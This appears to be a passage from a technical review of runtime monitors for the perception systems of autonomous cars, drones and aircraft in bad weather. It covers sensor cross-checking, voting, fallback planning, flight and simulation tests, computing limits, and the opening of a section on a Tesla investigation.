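A drone can carry only a small, low-power radar. Halving the antenna's area halves its gain, which is its ability to concentrate power in one direction. Because the same antenna sends and receives, the echo weakens by 6 decibels and the detection range shrinks by about 30%. In the earlier example, the margin for detecting the pedestrian in dry weather would fall from 8 decibels to 2, leaving little to offset signal loss in rain.

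Ground clutter takes up more of the map as well. When a drone flies at 10 metres per second at a height of 50 metres, the ground directly below it has no closing speed, ground 60 metres away along the beam approaches at 5.5 metres per second, and ground 100 metres away approaches at 8.7. Ground echoes therefore spread over many cells, raise the CFAR threshold around them and can hide a weak echo just as rain does. A mast is especially hard to detect because it approaches at nearly the same speed as the ground around it.

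Two of the monitors described above might nevertheless work better in the air. At a height of 50 metres, a drone should receive almost no echoes from within 50 metres except those off its own rotors, so rain would stand out clearly at short range. The ground should also always return an echo from a known distance, which suits a blockage monitor. Over a calm lake, though, most of a slanting beam reflects away from the drone, and a monitor without a map could wrongly report the missing echo as a covered sensor.

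## Simulations of the whole vehicle or drone

Engineers can use a simulation to count the collisions a monitor prevents and the needless stops it causes, which they cannot do with recorded images. When the monitor raises an alarm, the simulated car brakes or the drone lands, and engineers can replay the same journey with the monitor off to compare the outcomes. Suppose a team simulates 100 drives in fog. With the monitor off, 20 drives end in a collision. With it on, 6 of those 20 still do, and the car also stops in 12 of the 80 drives that would have ended safely. The monitor has prevented 14 collisions and caused 12 needless stops.

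Many simulation studies only record when the alarm went off and calculate afterwards whether the car could have stopped in time. They leave out any harm the fallback might cause.

### Cross-checking camera, radar and lidar

Sensors that cover the same stretch of road should report the same objects, so a disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) turned this idea into a diagnostic graph of tests and possible faults, with a line connecting each test to the faults that could make it fail.

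A small graph for one object needs three possible faults: the camera, the radar or the lidar is wrong about whether something is in the lane. Three tests compare the sensors in pairs. The table shows the results when a deer stands on the road:

| Situation | Camera–radar | Camera–lidar | Radar–lidar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the deer | fail | fail | pass | Camera wrong (correct) |
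| Camera misses the deer, lidar out of range | fail | no test | no test | Camera or radar wrong |
| Camera and lidar miss the deer | fail | pass | fail | Radar wrong (incorrect) |
| All three miss the deer | pass | pass | pass | No fault (incorrect) |

When only the camera misses the deer, a camera fault explains both failed tests. Faults in both the radar and the lidar would explain them too, but the method chooses the smallest set of faults that fits the results. If the lidar cannot reach the deer, only the test between the camera and the radar remains, and it cannot show which of the two is wrong.

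Fog can make the method identify the wrong sensor as faulty. If fog hides the deer from both the camera and the lidar, the explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar detected an object that isn't there, even though only the radar is right. With $n$ sensors compared in pairs, the method can guarantee a correct diagnosis for at most $(n-1)/2$ simultaneous faults, which is one fault for three sensors and two for five. Even this guarantee requires every test to fail whenever exactly one of its two sensors is wrong.

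Antonante and colleagues also describe a version that weighs the explanations by probability. Suppose an object is in the lane 10% of the time, and the radar always detects it but also reports a ghost 2% of the time when the lane is empty. In clear weather, the camera and the lidar each independently miss 5% of real objects. The radar alone then reports a ghost 1.8% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.02$) and a real object 0.025% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.05$), so an object reported only by the radar is real in about 1 case in 70.

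If fog makes the camera and lidar miss the same 40% of real objects, lone reports of real objects rise to 4% of the time, and about two-thirds of all lone reports are of real objects. The test results are the same as in clear weather, but the car should now brake. A cross-check must therefore use probabilities that change with the weather and allow for sensors failing together.

### The Apollo experiments of 2022

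Antonante and colleagues tested diagnostic graphs on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The perception networks are now out of date, but the experiments are still a detailed test of cross-checking.

The simulated car had a lidar, a radar and a front camera for detecting obstacles. Apollo produces one object list per sensor and then fuses the three into a fourth. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared the lists in pairs. They checked whether two lists contained the same number of objects, whether matching objects were within 2.5 metres of each other and whether they had the same label. The team simulated ten scenarios, including a hidden pedestrian, an overturned lorry and a cyclist, at different times of day and in rain and fog.

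The table compares four ways of interpreting the test results. Identification means deciding which faults are present, and detection means deciding only whether any fault is present.

| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable set of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Fixed ranking of the lists | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Everything in a failed test is faulty | 84.9% | 89.1% |

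The fixed ranking always places the radar first for reliability, followed by the fused list, the lidar and the camera. It came within a percentage point of the probabilistic graph at identifying faults and was better at detecting them, because the graph sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm and so misses some faults. The simpler rules were the better choice for a monitor that only has to trigger a fallback.

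Identification accuracy is also misleadingly high, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The probabilistic graph identified only about 67% of the faults that occurred, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the alarm went off 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop, which left about 5.8 seconds of warning. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm went off an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The team calculated that the car could have stopped but did not observe it stopping, because the alarm did not operate the brakes.

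The long warning time depends on the low speed. The vehicle was travelling at a constant 8.43 metres per second, and the alarm came about 61 metres before the deer. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would need 75 metres to stop with the same braking force.

The alarm also stopped partway through the approach, when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Both the lidar and the camera missed the deer, so their lists of detected objects matched and the test passed. A car that resumed driving as soon as the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that takes into account that an object is unlikely to have vanished just because it left one sensor's view.

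### Voting inside a safety zone

*Connected Dependability Cage*, published in April 2026, uses a majority vote instead of a graph. An object inside a safety zone around the car passes to the next stage only if most of the independent perception paths confirm it. The software calculates the zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not raise an alarm. Two detections agree if their class, distance and dimensions differ by less than limits taken from a hazard analysis.

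A majority vote removes ghosts but adds misses. Suppose each of three paths misses 10% of real objects and reports a ghost in 1% of empty scenes, all independently:

| Rule | Real objects missed | Empty scenes with a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| One path is enough | 0.1% | 3% |
| Majority needed | 2.8% | 0.03% |

In fog, the majority rule could perform much worse than it does in the table. Whenever neither the camera nor the lidar can detect a pedestrian, the vote rejects the radar's correct report. A safer design would treat a lone report inside the zone as a reason to slow down, even if it doesn't justify an emergency stop.

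The researchers tested the design on a real Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The car ran only two networks, one for the camera and one for the lidar, so a majority vote could not override a faulty path, and the car stopped when the two disagreed. In one test, the researchers stuck a poster of a car to a box and placed the box on the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network gave it no label, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the zone.

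A second monitor, which detects unfamiliar images, stopped the car for a person lying on the road. After the researchers retrained the network on that recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This result is weak evidence about other unusual poses, because the network had just been trained on this one. The tests did not include bad weather or produce a miss rate. They also left out the planned switch to a simpler lidar system without a neural network.

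### Five networks behind one camera

Running different networks on the same camera image also produces several votes. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a February 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this with five object detectors. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, which was the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

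The first set had 972 scenarios, which combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Among the weather factors, fog density and sun height affected detection most. The lowest sun position in the first set was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the result for sun height mainly reflects darkness, not glare.

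Rain might have mattered more if the study had included its effect on braking. The study's formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres on wet asphalt, twice the dry figure, but the researchers used the dry distance in all weather. A network that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would have passed the test, although the car could not have stopped in time.

The detectors often disagreed when the image was difficult, so a monitor could use the spread of their confidence scores as an alarm. On one simulated rainy night, with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 14 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. The spread was wide throughout this part of the approach.

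In a test with a real car, a person stood partly in front of a stop sign as the car approached at 25 miles per hour. At the car's stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors had a confidence near zero. Because they agreed, an alarm based on disagreement would not have gone off. Comparing different networks can reveal mistakes, but it cannot recover an object that is barely visible in the camera image they share.

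### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's driver-assistance software relies on cameras, and the company argues that additional sensors create ambiguity. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on. A wrong choice leads to a collision or unnecessary hard braking. Supporters of using several sensors reply that the disagreement is useful because it exposes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

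The diagnostic graph supports part of Tesla's argument. One failed test cannot show which sensor is wrong, and when two sensors fail together, the obvious explanation is incorrect. Cross-checking also produces false alarms, which made up about 15% of the faults that Apollo's probabilistic graph reported.

Removing the radar eliminates the disagreement but leaves the camera's error. In the deer scenario, a car with only a camera would have missed the deer, and no failed test would have revealed the mistake. The software can also slow the car before determining which sensor is right. Slowing down gives every sensor a closer view and shortens the stopping distance, though it also causes some needless delays.

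Bad weather limits the benefit of extra sensors because it can degrade several at once. In the measurements described earlier, dense fog hid pedestrians from both camera and lidar, and a cloudburst almost hid a target from the radar. Because such failures aren't independent, engineers can't multiply the sensors' separate miss rates to estimate how often all of them will miss an object. A second sensor helps most when the weather affects it differently from the first, as with a camera and a radar in fog.

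This evidence favors using several sensors, provided the software becomes more cautious when they conflict and doesn't simply follow the majority. A direct comparison would be more convincing, but neither the Apollo experiments nor the car-park tests ran the same car with and without radar in the same bad weather and counted both collisions and needless stops. Records of Tesla crashes in poor visibility don't provide that comparison either.

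### Predicting a collision instead of detecting unfamiliar input

All these cross-checks look for errors in perception, but some errors are harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues propose predicting whether the vehicle is about to violate a safety rule. As in the earlier studies of unfamiliar images, out-of-distribution (OOD) input was often harmless. In a standard control exercise, a controller often kept a pole balanced on a cart even when changes to gravity or the pole made the motion very unlike the training data.

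For a car, the monitor works as follows:

1. A neural network takes the car's last five recorded states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor finds the closest approach to any obstacle along the predicted path and subtracts the required minimum distance. The result is the safety margin.
3. It raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.
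4. Once the five steps have passed, it compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the allowance.

Suppose the required distance is 0.3 metres and the predicted closest approach is 0.45 metres. The margin is 0.15 metres, so an allowance of 0.2 metres triggers an alarm even though no violation is predicted.

The adjustment follows a simple rule:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - e_t)$$

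The allowance covers a share $1-\delta_t$ of past prediction errors. The value $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Each excess lowers $\delta$ by 0.0045, which increases the allowance, and each step without one raises $\delta$ by 0.0005. These changes balance when the allowance is too small in one step out of ten. This rate holds for any kind of input, but only as a long-run average. Over 200 steps, the allowance is guaranteed to be sufficient only about 80% of the time, and the failures could all occur at the most dangerous moments.

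Unfamiliar conditions make the predictions worse and the allowance larger, which leads to more false alarms. Lin and colleagues counter this by retraining the prediction network on the paths it predicted badly.

The monitor was tested on a simulated model car that uses 21 lidar rays to steer through a corridor 1.5 metres wide. Removing three or five rays, or adding random noise of up to 1 metre, made the input unfamiliar. With five rays missing, the prediction without any allowance caught 48% of the violations, and a fixed allowance raised this to 56%. The full method caught more violations than the alternatives in nearly all the tests, which also included a race car among up to five other vehicles. The monitor can warn at most five steps ahead.

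The method has a serious gap in fog. Lin and colleagues gave the monitor error-free knowledge of the car's state and all obstacles, so the missing rays affected only the steering. On a real road, if the perception network missed a pedestrian, the monitor's list of obstacles would omit that pedestrian too, and the predicted path would look clear. The method could reduce false alarms from a perception monitor, for example by ignoring errors that do not affect the path, but it cannot replace one.

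### Planning the fallback before the alarm

An alarm helps only if a safe fallback is still possible when it goes off. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore plan the fallback in advance. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

Their controller makes two plans at every step. The first continues the mission using the camera. The second is a fallback that brings the drone to a safe state, such as standing in a field, using only measurements that don't need the camera, such as speed and orientation. Both plans must start with the same action, so the drone can still follow the fallback if the alarm goes off after that action.

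In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down, and it committed to crossing only once it had found a plan for reaching the far side without its camera. Another controller began to look for a landing spot only after the camera failed, and its drone came down on the road. In another simulation, the camera failed 1.5 seconds into a landing. The drone with a fallback plan climbed away, while one without crashed.

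These simulations show why the planning matters, but the drone had a perfect monitor. Sinha and colleagues also tested an imperfect monitor, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Rain, snow or darkness could set in during a run. The monitor used reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

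To set the alarm threshold, the team simulated 100 runs and noted the monitor's score when the network's error first exceeded 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They then set the threshold low enough to catch all but a chosen share $\delta$ of these failures. With $n$ recorded failures, the probability of missing a failure in a new run is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A useful monitor therefore needs at least 19 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and at least 999 to guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%.

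In 900 new runs, the miss rate stayed within this limit at every setting. The false alarm rate was close to zero even when the limit was 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The other stops turned out to be unnecessary because the network's errors would not have caused a failure.

This is the clearest demonstration of a monitor and a fallback working together, but the guarantee holds only if new runs have the same mix of weather as the 100 calibration runs. A monitor calibrated in rain and snow would have no guarantee for fog. Stopping on a runway is also much easier than landing a drone, and the study did not combine the imperfect monitor with the drone. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, which would be a problem for a car that meets a short bank of fog.

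### Correcting the estimate

A system can also respond to unreliable perception by acting on a more cautious estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, published in September 2026, does this for a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The researchers collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values in CARLA under 20 weather settings. They trained a second network on these pairs to predict the range of true situations that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous situation in that range.

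Suppose the perception network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, and the training data suggest a true distance between 20 and 33 metres. The controller behaves as if the distance were 20 metres and brakes earlier. In clear weather the range is narrower, so the correction changes little.

The simulations covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather settings and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real perception networks, it was safe in the 9 scenarios with clear weather but left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. In these 33, the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction did not make it safe by having it stop or drive very slowly.

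In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true situation lay outside the predicted range at some point. On test data, the range contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. A car makes many estimates per minute, so an 8.8% error rate produces frequent errors, although most are harmless.

The results also depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
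|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 |

All three cars used the same perception networks and correction method, so an experiment on recorded images would have given them the same score. Yet one car still failed in most of the bad-weather scenarios. Engineers who change the controller therefore need to retest the monitor or correction.

### How realistic is the simulated weather?

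These results apply outside simulation only if the simulated sensors fail in the same way as real ones. Several of the studies used much simpler errors than those measured in real weather. Lin and colleagues added evenly distributed random noise to lidar rays, whereas real fog produces false echoes close to the sensor and removes echoes from distant objects. Sinha and colleagues represented a failed drone camera by a random position estimate, and the resulting jump is easier to notice than a slow drift.

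The NIST study acknowledges that CARLA simplifies weather effects and that its camera images stay sharp even at high speed. CARLA also sets fog as a percentage that does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so engineers cannot use the finding that fog matters most to decide at what visibility a car should slow down. The researchers compared their simulations with real drives towards a partly hidden stop sign and found similar drops in confidence, but this supports the simulated obstructions more than the simulated weather.

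When simulations are used to test cross-checking, it matters most whether the simulated sensors fail together. If simulated fog leaves one sensor's data clean, as in the *FogDrive* dataset, cross-checking can look more effective than it would be on the road.

Simulated scenarios also do not show how often danger occurs. The researchers deliberately tested the correction method in extreme weather, so their 45 unsafe scenarios out of 54 do not mean that five out of six real drives would be unsafe.

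Engineers could check a simulator by driving through real fog, measuring the visibility and simulating the same drive. They would then compare the real and simulated drives on the distance at which the perception network first detects an object, the number of frames in a row in which it misses the object, and how often the camera, lidar and radar all miss the same object at once. If only the camera's results match, engineers can use the simulator to test a camera monitor but not a cross-check between sensors.

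## Flight and field tests

In a flight or road test, a perception monitor has to deal with changing light and vibration while running on a computer the vehicle can carry. Few teams have published such tests. The most detailed are a series of drone flights by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in October 2022. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the equipment and the results.

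### People on a landing site

The test imitated an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing site. A six-rotor drone flew a fixed route over an airfield at Cochstedt with its camera pointing down, and an object detector drew a box around each person it found. Mannequins replaced people so that nobody had to stand under the drone. The team had trained the detector on a public set of aerial images and pictures from its own earlier flights.

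Over twelve flights, the camera recorded 6,993 images. The team deliberately broke its own flight limits on six of them:

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the flight limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | straight down | yes |
| 3 | 20 m | 5 m/s | straight down | yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | straight down | no, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | straight down | no, too high |
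| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | straight down | no, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | tilted by 45° | no, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | straight down | no, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | straight down, tape on lens | yes |

### Two monitors and a safety switch

The first monitor checks the flight conditions against the detector's operational design domain (ODD). The drone must be 20 to 50 metres above the ground, fly no faster than 10 metres per second, keep its camera within 10 degrees of vertical and stay inside mapped boundaries. Height matters because a person seen from 80 metres covers a quarter as many pixels as one seen from 40 metres. The monitor calculates height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height in an elevation map from the drone's satellite-measured altitude, since satellite positioning does not give it directly.

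The second monitor examines the image. It calculates four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255, the highest possible value. It reveals images that are too dark or overexposed.
- Saturation is the average colour intensity, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it by washing out colours.
- Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels, and serves as a substitute for contrast.
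- The edge measure is the share of pixels where brightness changes abruptly. A standard filter gives each pixel a value for this change, and values of 25 or more count as edges.

If $p_i$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An image that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 1. If fog squeezed the same image into 16 equally common levels, the entropy would be 0.5.

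Fixed limits on these numbers exclude extreme images, such as very dark ones. The monitor can also compare the numbers with those of the training images, one at a time or together, using the Mahalanobis distance described earlier for the joint comparison.

A safety switch combines the two monitors and accepts the detector's boxes only if the flight conditions are inside the ODD and the image resembles the training data. Flight 12 shows why both checks are needed, since tape blurred the camera while the drone stayed within every limit of the first monitor. However, combining the monitors raises the false alarm rate. If one monitor rejects 10% of the good images and the other rejects a different 5%, the switch rejects 15%.

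### Results of the drone flights

The team picked 587 images at random and labelled the 684 figures in them by hand. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the figures the detector finds.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

These results also limit how many of the detector's misses the first monitor could have let through. Across all flights, the detector found about 350 figures and missed about 335. It found 87% of the figures inside the ODD, so the ODD contained at most about 400 figures, of which the detector missed at most about 50. The monitor would therefore have rejected the images containing at least 280 of the 335 missed figures. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct detections it would also have rejected, so the loss of availability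 is unknown.

The size of the improvement depends on how often the drone left its ODD. In half the flights, the drone was deliberately flown outside one of the ODD's limits, and a drone that rarely left its ODD would gain much less. The improvement came entirely from filtering by height, camera angle and speed. All the flights took place in daylight and good weather, so the results are not evidence that the monitor can detect weather-degraded data.

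Inside the operational design domain, the detector still missed 13% of the figures. The team suggests hovering over the site for a few seconds to examine it several times, but a figure that blends into the ground in one image will probably do so in the next, which would limit the benefit. The 587 images also have limited variety because every flight used the same route and the mannequins stood in only two arrangements.

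#### Tape on the lens

The last flight used three layers of transparent tape to imitate a degraded lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, probably because blur spreads light between neighbouring pixels without changing the overall mix of grey levels much. Only the edge measure separated the images taken with tape from those taken without it. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have classified every image correctly.

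The result is clear, but it covers only one strong, uniform blur. A raindrop blurs only part of the image, and fog may barely affect a camera that looks straight down. With a visibility of one kilometre, the ground 40 metres below keeps about 89% of its contrast, so the edge measure might look normal even if the drone could not see a distant mast. Smooth tarmac has few edges and could cause a false alarm, as with the blockage detector described earlier. The team did not report the detector's errors on the taped flight separately, so the test shows that the monitor can detect blur but does not show how much blur the detector can tolerate.

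Dario and colleagues later used the same four measures in the runway monitor described earlier.

#### No connection to the autopilot

The German monitors sent their results to an operator's screen on the ground. They were not connected to the autopilot, so no alarm made the drone hover, divert or abort a landing. The flights therefore provided no data on warning times or the fallback.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a flight test of an emergency-landing fallback without a weather monitor. A small drone had to choose a roof to land on. It landed on a roof garden and avoided roofs with a fire, building work or parked vehicles. A motion-capture system tracked the drone's position throughout, but a drone flying in fog over a city would have no such system.

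### Landing guidance in glare and at dusk

In March 2021, the Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested a camera-based landing aid for small aeroplanes on eighteen approaches in Florida, using a Cessna 182 with a camera under its wing. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system gave good guidance on three approaches to an unfamiliar runway, despite severe glare from the low sun on the first few approaches of that flight. As the light faded, the system detected the runway later, but still from more than a nautical mile away. On the final landing, in light well below its stated limits, it did not detect the runway and gave no guidance. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it.

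The system's out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor was unfinished and switched off during the flights, but a simpler check based on the system's uncertainty did work. On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not identify the right one. Its uncertainty became very high, and it withheld guidance. Between airports, however, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

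The team later tested the OOD monitor on false detections collected in flight. At the chosen threshold, precision was 0.986 and recall was 0.964. Recall rises as the threshold becomes more lenient, so these figures seem to count accepted runway images as positives. If so, the monitor accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway images, and 1.4% of the images it accepted were false detections. The genuine images it rejected showed runways that were very close, very distant or hard to see. Fog would make many more runways hard to see, so the false alarm rate in good visibility does not reliably predict the rate in fog.

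*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural network's output against the known shape of the runway. The network locates points such as the runway's corners, and the software finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit them best. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in position and orientation, so the software can check the fit. If one corner is badly misplaced, the fit is poor and the monitor rejects the result. But the monitor misses the error if all four corners shift together in a way that matches another possible aircraft position. The team tested the method on a set of runway images, not in flight.

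### A camera monitor for taxiing aircraft

A monitor is easier to use during taxiing, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. NASA researchers and colleagues built one for a neural network that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a centreline using a camera on the wing. They tested the system only on a simulated runway in the flight simulator X-Plane.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) lists the rules of a monitor for a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway's centerline. Image brightness must stay within a range, and blur, which can indicate fog, must stay below a limit. The network may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30, because its training images all showed 9:00 lighting. Later in the day, the aircraft's own shadow falls on the runway and the steering fails.

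The monitor handles dirt on the lens in more detail. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, first placed a black square at different positions in the simulated image and recorded where it disrupted the steering. The riskiest areas were near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor then works as follows:

1. A conventional algorithm finds the blocked parts of the image.
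2. The monitor compares them with the map of risky areas and calculates a weighted risk.
3. It checks whether a high risk persists, and whether something else, such as darkness, explains it.
4. If the risk remains, it switches to a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

The map of risky areas solves the problem that the size of a blockage is a poor indicator of its danger. The later version can also switch to a second network, which steers less well overall but is less sensitive to dirt. Another rule limits how often the system may switch, to keep it from alternating rapidly.

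Waiting to see whether an error persists can delay the alarm considerably. One example rule raises an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft would move almost 9 metres sideways in that time. This is within the 40-foot (about 12-metre) limit the researchers used in much of their analysis. But for TaxiNet, a similar network, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The aircraft would cross that limit in less than two seconds.

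The NASA studies show when the steering network fails, but they don't report the monitor's miss rate or false alarm rate. Their most useful result for weather is that the positions where a blockage is risky differ between networks.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a taxiing monitor that relies less on the camera. It estimates the distance from the centreline using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. If the aircraft is heading too far from the centreline, the monitor orders it to slow down or halt. Slowing down first gives the estimates time to improve and avoids some needless stops. Another check tests whether the camera image resembles the training data and lets the aircraft return to normal operation. The fallback tested by Sinha and colleagues could not do this. Fog does not disable GPS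 or inertial sensors, so this design is less exposed to a common-cause failure.

Boeing has since demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. Boeing (2025) describes a system in which pilots would constantly watch the aircraft and its surroundings. Neither account includes results for an automatic monitor.

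### Computing power and sensor access

A slow computer delays both the perception network and any alarm based on its output. The table shows how far a vehicle travels between results or, for the fog estimator, during processing. The Cessna and car speeds are assumptions.

| Process | Time | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detector on the German drone | 0.07 s | 10 m/s | 0.7 m |
| Camera on the Cessna | 0.17 s | 33 m/s | 5.5 m |
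| Runway detector on the Cessna | 1.4 s | 33 m/s | 46 m |
| Taxiing monitor, in simulation | 1 s | 5 m/s | 5 m |
| Lee's lidar fog estimator for cars | 0.065 s | 25 m/s | 1.6 m |

The German team had to replace a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a much more powerful Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX. The detector then processed up to 15 images per second. An early prototype computer on the Cessna could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and the system lost track of the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns.

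Simple monitors add little to this load. The four image measures need only a few operations per pixel, and He and Schumann describe the extra computing for their rules as minimal compared with the network's. Monte Carlo dropout adds far more. Running the German drone's detector ten times per image would reduce its rate from 15 images per second to 1.5.

A car can carry and power a larger computer than a drone can, but no one seems to have published measurements of a perception monitor's load on a production car's computer. Lee's fog estimator might run more slowly if it shared a computer with the car's other software.

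Poor access to sensor data can be just as limiting. The German monitor needed the drone's height, speed and orientation, but the software version that could share them was unstable. The team therefore added a second flight controller to supply the monitor with this data, while the first flew the drone. The network and both monitors still shared one computer, so a single crash could have disabled them all. Cars usually have more sensors to compare, but suppliers may hide the raw signals, as with the commercial radar described earlier.

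Extra sensors add weight and use power, which shortens a small drone's flights. In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues propose checking the output of the drone's camera-based neural network against a map instead. If the network stopped recognising mapped buildings in fog, the mismatch would reveal the failure. People and vehicles are not on the map, so the method scores each detection of them by how plausible its location is, with a person on a pavement scoring higher than one on a roof. A person the network misses gets no score, so the method can't directly catch the most dangerous error. The method is still a concept and has no flight results.

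Monitors that check only the aircraft's own state are further along in testing than perception monitors. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) tested such monitors on recorded logs, then in simulation, and then in flights on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kilograms. They used RTLola, the same software that checked height, speed and camera angle in the German test. They kept the same rules at every stage and changed only the connection to the aircraft. Perception monitors are harder to transfer because a new camera can change the image measures and require new thresholds.

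### Tests in real rain, fog and snow

No one appears to have published a trial, on the road or in flight, that counted a perception monitor's misses and false alarms while it ran live in natural rain, fog or snow. Manufacturers may have run such trials without publishing them.

The closest studies each lack some part of a full field test, in which an alarm for degraded sensor data would run on a moving vehicle in real adverse conditions. Hassen measured radar signals in a real storm, but the radar was stationary. Lee drove towards a parked car in fog, but to test an estimate of detection range rather than an alarm. Keser and colleagues tested monitors on images of real weather, but not on a moving vehicle. The Florida flights encountered real glare, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor was switched off.

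One reason for the gap, as Xia and colleagues point out, is that nobody can schedule rain or repeat it with the same intensity and traffic. They add that road tests are a costly way to cover rare conditions. In aviation, the operational design domain (ODD) also keeps tests away from bad weather. The German operation was limited to good weather, and the Florida system required at least 4 kilometres of visibility. These limits protect the aircraft, but they leave the monitor untested in the conditions it is supposed to detect.

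In the German flights, the team could break the height and speed limits safely because the network and monitors had no control over the drone. A similar test could run a network and its monitor in a car while a person drives through worsening fog and an instrument records the visibility. Researchers would label the network's errors afterwards and compare them with the monitor's alarms. This would give a miss rate, a false alarm rate and the time between the alarm and the first serious error, but it would not show the effect of a fallback. The researchers would need many separate spells of fog, not just many images.

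## Accident records and operating experience

Accidents show how monitors perform in weather and traffic that test teams did not choose. A US investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software concerns a runtime monitor that should have warned drivers when glare, fog or dust degraded the cameras.

### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system", which it sent to existing and new cars as a software update. The system should alert the driver when it detects that the cameras' visibility is too poor.

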